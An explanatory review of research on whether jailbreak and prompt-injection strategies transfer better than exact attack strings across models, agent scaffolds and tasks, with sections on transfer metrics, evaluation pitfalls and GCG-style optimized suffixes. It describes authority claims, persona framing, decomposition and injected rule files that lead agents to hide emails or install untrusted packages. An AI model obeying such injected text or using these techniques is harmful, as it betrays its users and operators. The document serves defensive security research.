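# Do attack strategies transfer better than attack strings across AI models and tasks?

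## What are attack strategies and attack strings?

An attack on a large language model is usually text that gets the model to do something its developer, operator or user had ruled out. The attacker types the text into a chat window, or leaves it in a web page or email that the model will later read. Once an attack has worked, other people can reuse its exact wording, which is called the attack string, or put the idea behind it in new words. That idea, such as falsely claiming to be the system's administrator, is the attack strategy.

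Whether attack strategies or attack strings transfer better to new models and tasks matters a good deal for defense. If only strings transfer, defenders can prevent many attacks by collecting known strings and blocking them. But if strategies transfer, an attacker can reword a blocked string and use the same strategy.

The results in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggest how much a blocklist could miss. The researchers planted malicious instructions, mostly collected from live websites, in test pages that seven AI browsing agents had to read while doing a job for a user. Copied unchanged, the instructions worked on between 0.49% and 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. When an automated attacker could see each agent's response and revise the text, for up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. This comparison doesn't cleanly separate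 strings from strategies, because the fixed text got only one attempt and the automated attacker could switch to a new idea as well as reword the old one. Still, it means that a list of known texts covers only a small part of what a persistent attacker can do.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and agents

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to behave as they want. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to refuse certain kinds of request. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of how safety training fails, names GPT-4 and Claude as examples of models that have had it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training taught it to refuse.

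Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put the definition in symbols in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research. The attacker takes a harmful request *P* that a model *M* would refuse, applies some transformation *T*, and submits *T(P)* instead. The jailbreak succeeds if the reply, *M(T(P))*, fulfills *P*. The judge compares the reply with *P* because *T(P)* may disguise the request too well to be used as the standard.

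Prompt injection instead targets the instructions of a model's user or operator (the company or person that set the model up), making the model obey an attacker's text in their place. This is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The US standards agency NIST (2025) compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. The attacker can type the text to the model (direct injection) or place it in data that the model reads on someone else's behalf, such as an email or web page (indirect injection).

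People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as the programmer Willison (2024) complained. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *SoK*, a classification of prompt injections, that the categories overlap but neither contains the other. Making a support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the operator's rules. If a model has no operator instructions to override, coaxing forbidden content out of it is only a jailbreak.

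Indirect injection is mainly a problem for agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email, running code or buying things. An agent's scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting. Some researchers prefer the term "harness" or "framework". Researchers test agents by building scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios. Each specifies the user's task, where the attacker's text goes, the harmful action the attacker wants, and the criteria for success. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox, and succeeds if the assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

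### Four levels, from exact text to broad mechanism

For example, the operator of a shop's customer-service bot might tell it to answer every question in bullet points, while a customer would rather have paragraphs. If the customer's message gets the bot to answer in paragraphs, that message counts as a direct prompt injection because it overrode the operator's instruction, even though nobody was harmed.

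Suppose a customer succeeds with a two-sentence message, posing as a member of the shop's web team and asking for paragraphs. The exact text of that message is an attack string. An optimized suffix is also an attack string, but it is found by a computer search rather than written by a person, and it is often unreadable.

An attack template is fixed text with a slot for a request. The customer can turn the note into a template by replacing the words about paragraphs with a slot. The customer can then fill the slot with another request, such as to skip the greeting or answer in French, without changing the rest of the note.

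The strategy is the approach that stays the same even when the wording changes. In this example, it is to claim authority over the bot. An attacker could write the same claim as a curt order from a manager or as a friendly reminder about the new style guide, and neither has to share a phrase with the original note.

The broad mechanism is one level above the strategy and explains why the strategy works. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish six mechanisms. One is giving the model a reason to comply, which the false web-team member does, as would a customer who pleaded urgency or appealed to pity. Others include disguising the source of a text and changing the situation in which the model judges a request. NIST sorts manual jailbreaks into two groups. Attacks through competing objectives set the goal of following instructions against the model's safety goals. Attacks through mismatched generalization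 use inputs, such as encoded text, that the model can interpret but that its safety training did not cover.

In Xu and colleagues' notation, a string or template specifies the transformation *T* exactly, whereas a strategy describes only a family of transformations, from which a person or program must choose one. The skill of the person rewriting an attack can therefore affect how well its strategy appears to transfer.

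Authority claims are one of three strategies that come up again and again in the research:

- **Persona framing** tells the model to take on a character or role in which the unwanted behavior would be natural. The customer might ask the bot to reply as a Victorian letter writer who has never seen a bullet point.
- **An authority claim** asserts that the sender has the right to give the order. The role belongs to the speaker, whereas in persona framing it belongs to the model.
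- **Task decomposition** splits a task that the model would refuse into parts that look harmless on their own. The customer could ask for one fact at a time, so that no answer is long enough to need a list.

Decomposition also has a form specific to agents. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the attacker leaves the parts in separate places and the agent puts them together during its ordinary work.

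The boundaries between the levels are matters of degree. If the customer changes "web team" to "design team", the note could count as a new string from the same template or as a new wording of the same strategy. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition attempts into 27 strategies, but they also grouped successful attacks that were almost copies of each other. The largest group held 63 submissions, all from one participant, which presented the interaction as a simulation with a control panel. With minimal changes, these worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The group covers more than one string but is much narrower than a strategy. The team formed the groups by linking any two attacks whose similarity score, computed from numerical representations of their text, exceeded 0.8. A different cutoff would have produced different groups.

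Xu and colleagues have the same difficulty. They separate "strategy-based" from "template-based" jailbreaks, but they put DAN, a well-known persona attack, in the strategy category. They count fewer than ten variants of DAN per goal, which makes it close to a template in practice.

It can also be hard to tell whether a reworded attack still uses the same strategy. Willison quotes researchers who rewrote attack texts to look less like the format a model expects inside a role tag, the label that marks who is speaking. The two versions say the same thing to a human reader, but average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. This may show that wording matters more than ideas. Alternatively, the strategy may have been to imitate a trusted format, in which case the rewriting removed the strategy and kept only the message. Both readings are fair, and the choice depends on how specifically one describes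 the strategy.

Most attacks also use more than one strategy. Dziemian and colleagues assigned an average of four to each attempt, so when an attack succeeds, it can be hard to tell which strategy made it work.

### Four directions of transfer

A successful attack has worked for one request, on one model, in one scaffold and in one scenario. It may also transfer to a different request, model, scaffold or scenario, and the customer-service bot example illustrates what each kind of transfer would involve.

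| The attack carries over to | What changes | In the customer-service example |
|---|---|---|
| Another request | What the attacker asks for | The web-team note asks the bot to drop its greeting |
| Another model | The model that reads the text | The shop moves the bot to a different company's model |
| Another scaffold | The software around the model | The bot now reads messages from an email inbox and has tools for editing orders |
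| Another scenario | The task, the setting and the harmful outcome | The same claim of authority goes to a bot that handles refunds |

The first and last rows overlap for agents, since a scenario includes the outcome the attacker wants, but they are easier to separate for chat models.

NIST has separate terms for the first two directions. An attack is universal if it works on a range of separate queries, and transferable if it works on models other than the one it was found on. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) studied optimized strings on 13 open models. Among models that had learned to refuse by fine-tuning on examples, most strings also worked on new unsafe requests from five other domains. However, transfer from one model to another was inconsistent. A possible explanation is that the search fits a string to peculiarities of its source model,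 which remain when the request changes but may be absent from another model.

Changing the scaffold can matter even when the model stays the same, because the scaffold determines how text reaches the model and what the model can do in response. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models said in chat with what they did when they had tools. Models sometimes used a tool to carry out unsafe requests they had refused in chat, in some cases as many as 66% of them. An attacker's failure against a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the same model had tools.

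Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested the effect of the harness more directly by changing only the harness and keeping the model the same. They edited the setup documentation of software projects so that a coding agent would install packages from an untrusted source. When the source was an address on the local machine, the model caught the attack in 10 of 10 runs in the first harness and 9 of 30 in the second. When the source was an external web address, it caught the attack in 0 of 10 runs in the first harness and 10 of 10 in the second. These differences are too large to attribute to chance, and neither harness was safer in both cases.

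*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller differences when running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three scaffolds. Overall attack success ranged from 40.0% to 48.6%, though with 120 cases in the benchmark, some of that range could be noise. The agent's weakest point also varied by scaffold. Attacks hidden in its skill files (stored instructions for particular jobs) worked more often than email attacks in one scaffold, but less often in another.

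Some attack text still works on a different framework or model. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tested malicious text written for an agent in one framework, OpenHands, on agents that ran the same model in other frameworks. In one of these, Pi Coding Agent, one measure of success stayed above 90% for all five targeted software packages, while a second ranged from 46% to 93%. The text also remained effective on a different model in the same framework. It was placed in rule files, which tell a coding agent how to work on a project, and it may have transferred across frameworks because they treat such files similarly.

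How plausible an attack seems depends on the scenario. Wei and colleagues found that attacks were least successful in a legal setting, where attorney-client privilege gave the agent a reason for caution, and most successful in managing computer infrastructure, where emergencies are common and sharing technical details is part of the job. The best strategy may also depend on the type of agent. When Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful strategies for each type (tool-using, coding and computer-operating), only one strategy appeared on more than one list. Participants chose what to try and where, so uneven effort may explain some of that difference.

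In the extreme case, an attack is no longer an attack when the scenario changes. Chang and colleagues describe a document with a sentence telling the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user asked for a summary, but has acted correctly if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions.

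## How is transfer measured, and what makes a comparison fair?

Suppose an attacker writes a set of prompts for one model, where 60% of them work, and then sends the same prompts to another model, where 30% work. The transfer rate is the success rate on a target model of attacks made for a source model, which here is 30%. Xu and colleagues define it this way in their "Security Cube", a set of measures for comparing jailbreaks, along with two related measures. One of these, the transfer ratio, is the transfer rate divided by the success rate on the source model, which here is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5.

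The ratio measures how much of an attack's success carries over to the target, not how dangerous the attack is there. An attack that succeeds 20% of the time on the source and 18% on the target has a ratio of 0.9, but an attack with a ratio of 0.5 is more dangerous to the target if it succeeds there more than 18% of the time. The ratio also becomes unstable when the source rate is low. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the attack with the highest average ratio, 2.62, had a transfer rate of only about 11%.

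The third measure, the concentration index, describes how evenly an attack's success is spread over several models. It adapts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Each model's success rate is divided by the sum of all the rates, and the index is the sum of the squares of these shares. If an attack breaks four models at rates of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the index is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.34. An attack that breaks all four equally often gets 0.25, the lowest possible value for four models, and one that breaks only one model gets 1. An attack that works 1% of the time on every model also gets 0.25, because only the shares count, so the index is informative only alongside the average success rate.

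Studies also differ in which attacks they count. Xu and colleagues include every prompt written for the source model, even those that failed against it. Dziemian and colleagues reran only competition attacks that had already succeeded at least once. Both report transfer rates, but the percentages aren't comparable.

### What it means for a strategy to transfer

These measures suit unchanged reuse, in which an attacker tries the same text on a new target. Strategies more often involve adapted reuse, in which the attacker keeps the idea but rewrites the text to suit the target. Because a strategy can be worded in many ways, "the strategy transfers" could mean that its average wording works on the target, or that at least one wording works within a set number of tries. It could also mean that strategies keep their ranking, so that the one that worked best on the source also works best on the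 target.

An attack's average success rate can be far below its best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) showed this in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* using PAIR, an automated attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target's responses. They told the rewriting model to rely on role-play, logical appeals or authority, and allowed it one, two or three rounds, then tested all nine configurations on the same 100 harmful requests. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the configurations succeeded 39.7% of the time on average. The best one, authority with three rounds, succeeded on 69% of requests. At least one of the three approaches succeeded on 88%, a measure the researchers call union coverage. The average is the right measure of what a typical attempt would achieve, while union coverage better describes the risk from a patient attacker. Union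 coverage is higher partly because three approaches together get three times as many tries as one.

Authority also had the highest average on Qwen3-0.6B, the other model tested with PAIR. Role-play and logical appeals swapped ranks, but the margins were under four percentage points, too small to mean much with 100 requests.

A larger experiment suggests that attack rankings change easily, even between nearly identical models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with small models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in random seed. They gave every model the same safety training twice, again varying the seed, and tried 91 attack templates on all 150 resulting models. When two models shared a pretraining run, the same template worked best on both in 67%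 of pairs. When they came from different runs on the same data, the figure was 27%.

Near-ties among 91 templates could explain some of these changes, but larger leads were also unreliable. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of pairs from different runs, compared with 2.2% of pairs from the same run.

Yet success rates carried over well in the same experiment. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found that the 10% of jailbreak prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run. Researchers studying the same models could therefore conclude that attacks transfer almost completely if they report average success, but that they usually don't if they report the best template.

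### Equal tries and equal feedback

An attacker who gets more tries will usually succeed more often. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For ten tries at 5% each, that chance is about 40%. A strategy tried in ten wordings will therefore seem to beat a string tried once by 40% to 5%, even if none of the wordings is better than the string.

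In BrowseSafe++, the experiment with browsing agents, the fixed text got one attempt per task and the automated attacker got up to 64. This difference could account for most of the gap in their success rates, which were 0.49% to 4.00% for the fixed text and 30.66% to 95.41% for the automated attacker. At the fixed text's rates, 64 independent tries would succeed at least once on 27% to 93% of tasks, close to the automated attacker's results.

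The real effect of the extra tries was probably smaller, because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each try succeeds 10% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average success rate is still 5% per try, but ten tries break 33% of the requests rather than 40%, and no number of tries can break more than half.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this mix of easy and hard requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how the chance of success varies between requests. For a large number of tries *N*, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N*ᵃ, where *a* is smaller if more requests are nearly unbreakable. With *a* = 0.4, making ten times as many tries cuts the unbroken share to about 40%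 of what it was. Since *a* differs between attacks, their ranking may change as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack that makes small random edits to a prompt started out behind a rival called ADV-LLM but was ahead by the fifteenth try.

Published comparisons often give attacks unequal numbers of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines one in which an attack that varied a model's sampling settings scored 0.89 and an optimized suffix scored 0.31. The original researchers had generated 392 responses per request for the first attack and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but had generated only one per request for the suffix.

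Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone by sending Llama 2 7B 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses unusually random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In the study that the requests came from, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 0.88 on the same model with about 50 tries, though with a different judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded). The rate without a jailbreak was high partly because some of the requests were barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

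In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of tries. On the open model Vicuna, an attack that kept rewriting the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 responses per request, while a fixed science-fiction template succeeded 32% of the time with one response. When both were allowed up to five responses, the template succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not fully explain the reversal. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that adapted text beats fixed text.

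A fair comparison of strategies with strings would give both sides the same number of tries. Ten wordings of a strategy should be compared with ten different stored strings, since an attacker with a collection of strings has no reason to keep sending the same one. Both sides should also get the same feedback. If the attacker with a strategy can read the target's refusals and revise, the attacker with strings should be able to read them and choose the next string accordingly.

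The comparison also needs a control in which the same person or model rewrites the attack with the same number of tries and the same feedback, but knows only the goal and not the strategy. If this attacker succeeds just as often, the success is due to rewriting in general and not to the strategy. A capable model may come up with authority claims on its own, though, so researchers would have to check which strategies it used.

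### Lucky picks, unreliable judges and weak targets

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same attack can succeed once and fail the next time. If 1,000 attacks each work 5% of the time on both the source and the target, about 50 will succeed on the first try at the source. If a researcher then tries only these 50 on the target, two or three will work. The success rate seems to fall from 100% to 5%, even though the attacks work equally often on the source and the target.

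Many of the competition's successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the model each had originally broken, so the right baseline for transfer is a rerun on the source model. If 50% of a set of attacks work again on the source and 30% work on the target, the transfer ratio is 0.6, not 0.3. To avoid lucky picks, Chang, Kuo and colleagues used half of a model's responses to choose the most effective prompts and the other half to measure their success. They also corrected their correlations between models for sampling noise, which would otherwise make even two identical models seem to differ.

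*CounterSteer* (2026), a paper on defending against indirect prompt injection, discusses a challenge in which participants could resubmit attacks against a second model. Under one defense, 4 of 88 resubmitted attacks worked, and under another, 14 of 36 did. Participants chose which attacks to resubmit, so neither figure is an estimate of how well all the successful attacks would have transferred.

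Taking several responses to each prompt reduces the noise, but researchers must then decide how to combine them. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) collected ten responses per prompt and had a judge score each one from 0 to 1. They call the average score the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. A prompt that gets one fully harmful response and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Using strength for strings and success for strategies would again make the tries unequal, because strategies would be judged on the best of ten responses and strings on the average.

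The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate across three models was 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. Of 50 responses from Vicuna, 31 just translated the request back into English.

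Judges based on language models make mistakes too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges on responses that people had already labeled. In a dataset without outright refusals, over a third of the responses that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. The most accurate judge, JADES, counted 3.9% of the failures in that dataset as successes and 5.8% of those in a second dataset, though the second dataset came from JADES's developers.

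A judge's small error rate adds up over many tries. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of failures, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed in about 40% of cases when it gets ten tries at each. Errors may also favor one kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that unreadable strings may be more likely to produce confused responses, which some judges mistake for compliance. This would make optimized suffixes look more effective than they are.

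A judge can also be more lenient with one target model than another. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models. If the judge recognizes 90% of real successes on the first model and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, the measured success rate will be 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second model, its measured rate will be 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so checking its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

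Agent tests partly avoid this because a program can check whether the agent took the harmful action. However, 34 of the competition's 41 scenarios also used a language model to judge what the agent told the user.

Finally, a weakly defended target raises the success rate of almost any attack. Vicuna answered 24% of Nguyen and colleagues' harmful requests with no jailbreak, while Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B answered none, according to the judge that rated how specific and convincing the answers were. A 34% success rate on Vicuna is therefore an improvement of only ten percentage points, and translated requests, which succeeded 6% of the time, did worse than the originals. Xu and colleagues likewise suspect that transfer ratios above 1 arise when the target has weaker safety training than the source.

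The scaffold or scenario can also make a target weak. The scenario in *CounterSteer* included two warnings to the model not to follow instructions in the data. Removing both raised the transfer rate of the same kind of attack from 7.0% to 25.4%. Removing either one alone made little difference.

### An ideal experiment

An experiment designed to avoid these problems would compare strings, templates and strategies across several models, scaffolds and scenarios. Researchers would first collect attacks on a source model. From each attack they would keep the exact string, make a template, and write a short description of the strategy. A person or model that had never seen the string would then write new wordings from the description, so that phrases from the original couldn't slip into them. Five attackers would get the same number of tries on every target:

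| Attacker | Starting material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | The request or instruction with no attack added | To measure how weak the target is |
| Strings | Several stored strings that use the strategy | To test unchanged reuse |
| Templates | The same texts with a slot for the new request | To test reuse with minimal changes |
| Strategy | The written description | To test adapted reuse |
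| No strategy | The goal alone | To measure what rewriting achieves by itself |

Each attacker would compete once without feedback and once with it. The baseline target would be the source model in its original scaffold and scenario, with fresh responses. Researchers would then change the model, the scaffold and the scenario one at a time, then together. This would show, for example, whether strategies keep their advantage when only the scaffold differs. People who didn't know which attacker had produced a response would check a sample of the judge's decisions for every attacker and target.

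A fair comparison looks at how much of its success on the source each attack keeps on the target. The success rate on the target isn't enough, because a strategy that beats the strings there may have been proportionally just as far ahead on the source. Suppose the strings succeed 60% of the time on the source and 15% on the target, while the strategy goes from 40% to 30%. The strategy transfers better because it keeps three quarters of its success, compared with one quarter for the strings. If the strategy had instead gone from 80% to 20%, it would still beat the strings on the target, but it would transfer no better than they do because it would also have kept only a quarter of its success.

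Such an experiment would be large but feasible. With five attackers, six models, three scaffolds, twenty scenarios and ten tries, each strategy would need 18,000 runs, or 36,000 with both feedback conditions. Testing seven strategies under both conditions would take 252,000 runs, slightly fewer than the roughly 272,000 attempts that participants made in the agent competition.

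## How well do machine-optimized strings transfer?

An optimized suffix often looks like random fragments of words and code, so it contains no obvious idea for an attacker to rephrase. To use it on another model, the attacker can only copy it without knowing whether it will work.

### How the search works

The best-known search method is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It needs access to the source model's internal numbers, so attackers run it on open models. GCG adds filler tokens (words and word fragments) to the end of a harmful request, then changes them to make the model more likely to begin its reply with a set phrase of agreement, because a model that starts by agreeing often goes on to answer.

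The program scores each candidate suffix by its loss:

loss = −log *p*(agreement phrase | request + suffix)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the phrase, and it rises as the phrase becomes less likely. The program picks tokens to swap using the gradient, a calculation of how small changes to the input would affect the loss. It tries a batch of swaps, keeps the best one and repeats, typically for hundreds of steps. To get a universal suffix, it adds up the losses for many requests. It can also add up the losses on several source models, to make the suffix more likely to work on others.

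In 2023, machine-optimized strings seemed to transfer well. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on small open models and tested them on commercial ones. The suffixes succeeded on 87% of requests with GPT-3.5, 66% with PaLM 2, 48% with Claude 1, 47% with GPT-4 and 2% with Claude 2. These figures count a request as broken if at least one of several suffixes worked, so the rate for a single suffix would be lower. Zou and colleagues suggested that success was higher on GPT models because they were related to one of the source models, Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

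### A wider range of targets

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), the final version of their study of 13 open models, Meade, Patel and Reddy tested whether the result held more generally. Six models had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. The other seven had not, and several had learned to refuse only by imitating example responses.

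The researchers used three sets of source models that had produced transferable suffixes in 2023, and made three suffixes on each set. Each search used 25 harmful requests and ran for up to 24 hours, longer on average than the original searches. To account for models that comply even without a suffix, they subtracted each model's attack success rate without a suffix from the rate with one. The average gain was close to zero on all six preference-trained models. Some suffixes did transfer to some of the models without preference training, such as Koala-7B and MPT-7B. Two other search methods, one of which produces readable text, gave similarly uneven results.

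The 2023 results may still be right. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment, they got similar success rates on four of the original models. They found no transfer to Llama 2, but the earlier team hadn't reported a transfer rate for that model. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They concluded that their results differed from the earlier ones because they had tested a wider range of targets.

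Some suffixes that failed to transfer barely worked even on their source model. Those made on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4.0 percentage points on average, so there was little success to transfer. Suffixes made on Vicuna are a better test of transfer because the search easily finds ones that work there, but they still failed on Llama 2, Gemma and Starling.

Preference training may not fully explain why these models resisted. Meade and colleagues used a standard dataset to preference-train a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the search broke it as quickly as a version trained only to imitate examples. Model size or the quality of the training data may matter too.

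Experiments with newer models also suggest that suffixes transfer best between closely related models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimized injection suffixes on Qwen3-4B and selected 20 pairs of user task and attacker's goal for which the optimization had succeeded. On the much larger Qwen3-235B, two versions of the attack succeeded 24.4% and 29.6% of the time. They mostly failed outside the Qwen family, although one version reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

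Transfer was stronger in *RouteHijack* (2026), a paper on mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and the attack searches for suffixes that interfere with this routing. Suffixes made on one model raised the average success rate on its siblings from 27.7% to 61.2%. Some of the siblings were versions of the same model with different later training, so they were more closely related than Llama 2 7B and 13B, where suffixes failed to transfer.

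There are exceptions to the family pattern, and a string can transfer from one company's model to another's. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), a program learned to write injection strings through repeated attempts against GPT-5-nano. One recurring nonsense pattern then worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash on up to 70 pairs of user task and attacker's goal. However, the program didn't discover this pattern unaided, because its instructions included examples of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the exception in the Qwen experiment, so it may be an easy target for this kind of text.

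### Suffixes that work on other requests

Suffixes transfer more readily to new requests on the same model. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) optimized 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%, even though the optimization did not reward success on other requests.

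Because suffixes vary, an attacker can make many and keep the best. In *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024), Huang, Shah and colleagues made one suffix for each of 50 requests. On Llama 2, the suffixes worked on 34% of the requests they were made for, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of all 50. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Scoring the best suffix on the same requests used to choose it exaggerates its strength, but luck can't easily explain a gap as large as Llama 2's.

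A suffix made for another request can work better than one made for the request itself. Huang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the search usually stops far from the best possible suffix, so chance largely determines how good each one is. Overfitting could also contribute, since a long search may fit the suffix too closely to the request's exact words. In *AnchorRep* (2026), suffixes with a high loss, which would count as failures in the search, worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss. The comparison covered only 15 suffixes from five models, though, so a few unusual ones could have produced the difference.

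### What predicts success

Researchers can study what a successful suffix does inside an open model. As a model processes text, it represents what it has read so far as long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The refusal direction points from the average point for harmless requests to the average point for harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that moving a model's activations in this direction makes it refuse harmless requests, and that removing their component in this direction makes it refuse harmful requests less often.

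Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used this direction to define three measures:

- **Refusal connectivity** is how far the request alone lies along the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push** is how far the suffix moves the activations back along that direction, away from refusal.
- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves them in all other directions.

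Suppose the refusal direction points right in two dimensions. A request is at (5, 1), and adding a suffix moves it to (2, 5). The refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

The team made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four small models, then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, giving 990,000 trials per model. With the other measures at their average, an increase of one standard deviation in suffix push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 on Qwen 2.5, Vicuna and Llama 2.

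Attacks succeeded less often on requests with higher refusal connectivity on three of the four models, and on Vicuna refusal connectivity mattered more than suffix push. The evidence on orthogonal shift is mixed. On its own, a larger shift was associated with more success on every model, but when the analysis included the other two measures, the relationship stayed positive on Qwen and Llama 3.2 and became negative on Vicuna and Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success on any model.

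These measures are better at explaining transfer than at forecasting it. An attacker can calculate suffix push only by running the suffix on the target model and reading its activations, which commercial providers don't expose. Suffix push is also close to the outcome it predicts, since a suffix that moves a model away from refusal almost by definition works.

Ball and colleagues therefore changed the search to reward suffix push. On Llama 3.2, this raised success across 20 requests from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six settings, but too strong a reward reduced it to about 1%. The gain supports a causal role for suffix push, but the rates are so low that the change would make little practical difference on this model.

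The same study found that transfer between two models can be lopsided. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked fairly often on Qwen, which was the easier model to break, while suffixes made on Qwen hardly ever worked on Llama 3.2. A transfer rate between two models therefore applies in only one direction.

On Gemma 2, Ben-Tov and colleagues found another sign of a strong suffix. Just before a model replies, it reads a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message. When an attack succeeded, the suffix dominated the information reaching these tokens, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing. The researchers call this hijacking, and more universal suffixes hijacked more strongly. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these tokens, nearly all the attacks failed.

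Hijacking was much weaker for ordinary text and for a handwritten jailbreak than for optimized suffixes. The suffixes may therefore exploit a weakness that readable attacks mostly don't use. If so, success with one kind of attack is a poor predictor of success with the other. Suppressing hijacking at least halved the suffixes' success with little loss of usefulness, but it might not stop attacks that use a persona or claim authority.

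### Is the search objective to blame?

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer with one exact phrase, even though a harmful answer can begin in many ways. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, argue that this steers the search towards suffixes that suit only the source model. They identify two unnecessary constraints. The model must produce a phrase that the input doesn't tell it to produce, and the search scores every token of that phrase, including formatting details that differ between models.

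They removed the first constraint by adding a readable instruction about how the answer should begin, and the second by scoring only the first few tokens. They also placed the optimized text before the request instead of after it. With Llama 3 8B as the source, average success on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%.

Success on the source model rose as well. Dividing the target rates by the source rates gives the transfer ratios:

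| Source model | Search | Success on source | Average success on targets | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original objective | 31.5% | 18.4% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | Both constraints removed | 85.2% | 50.3% | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original objective | 50.8% | 20.5% | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | Both constraints removed | 77.8% | 49.9% | 0.64 |

With the new objective, attacks optimized on Llama 3 became far more successful everywhere, but they retained the same share of their success on other models. Attacks optimized on Llama 2 also became more successful, and they retained a larger share. The new objective therefore clearly produces stronger attacks, but only the Llama 2 results are evidence that it makes them transfer better.

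Most of the improvement came from the readable instruction. With Llama 3 as the source, removing only the formatting constraint left average transfer at 14.1%, slightly below the original search, while adding only the instruction raised it to 44.8%. The resulting attack combines an optimized string with a plain-language request. The main comparison has no condition with the instruction but no optimized text, so some of the gain may come from the instruction alone.

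The new method still left a gap between weak and strong targets. Its success rate was 88.2% on Vicuna and 87.5% on Qwen2, but 21.0% on Llama 2, 13.5% on GPT-4 and 10.7% on Gemma.

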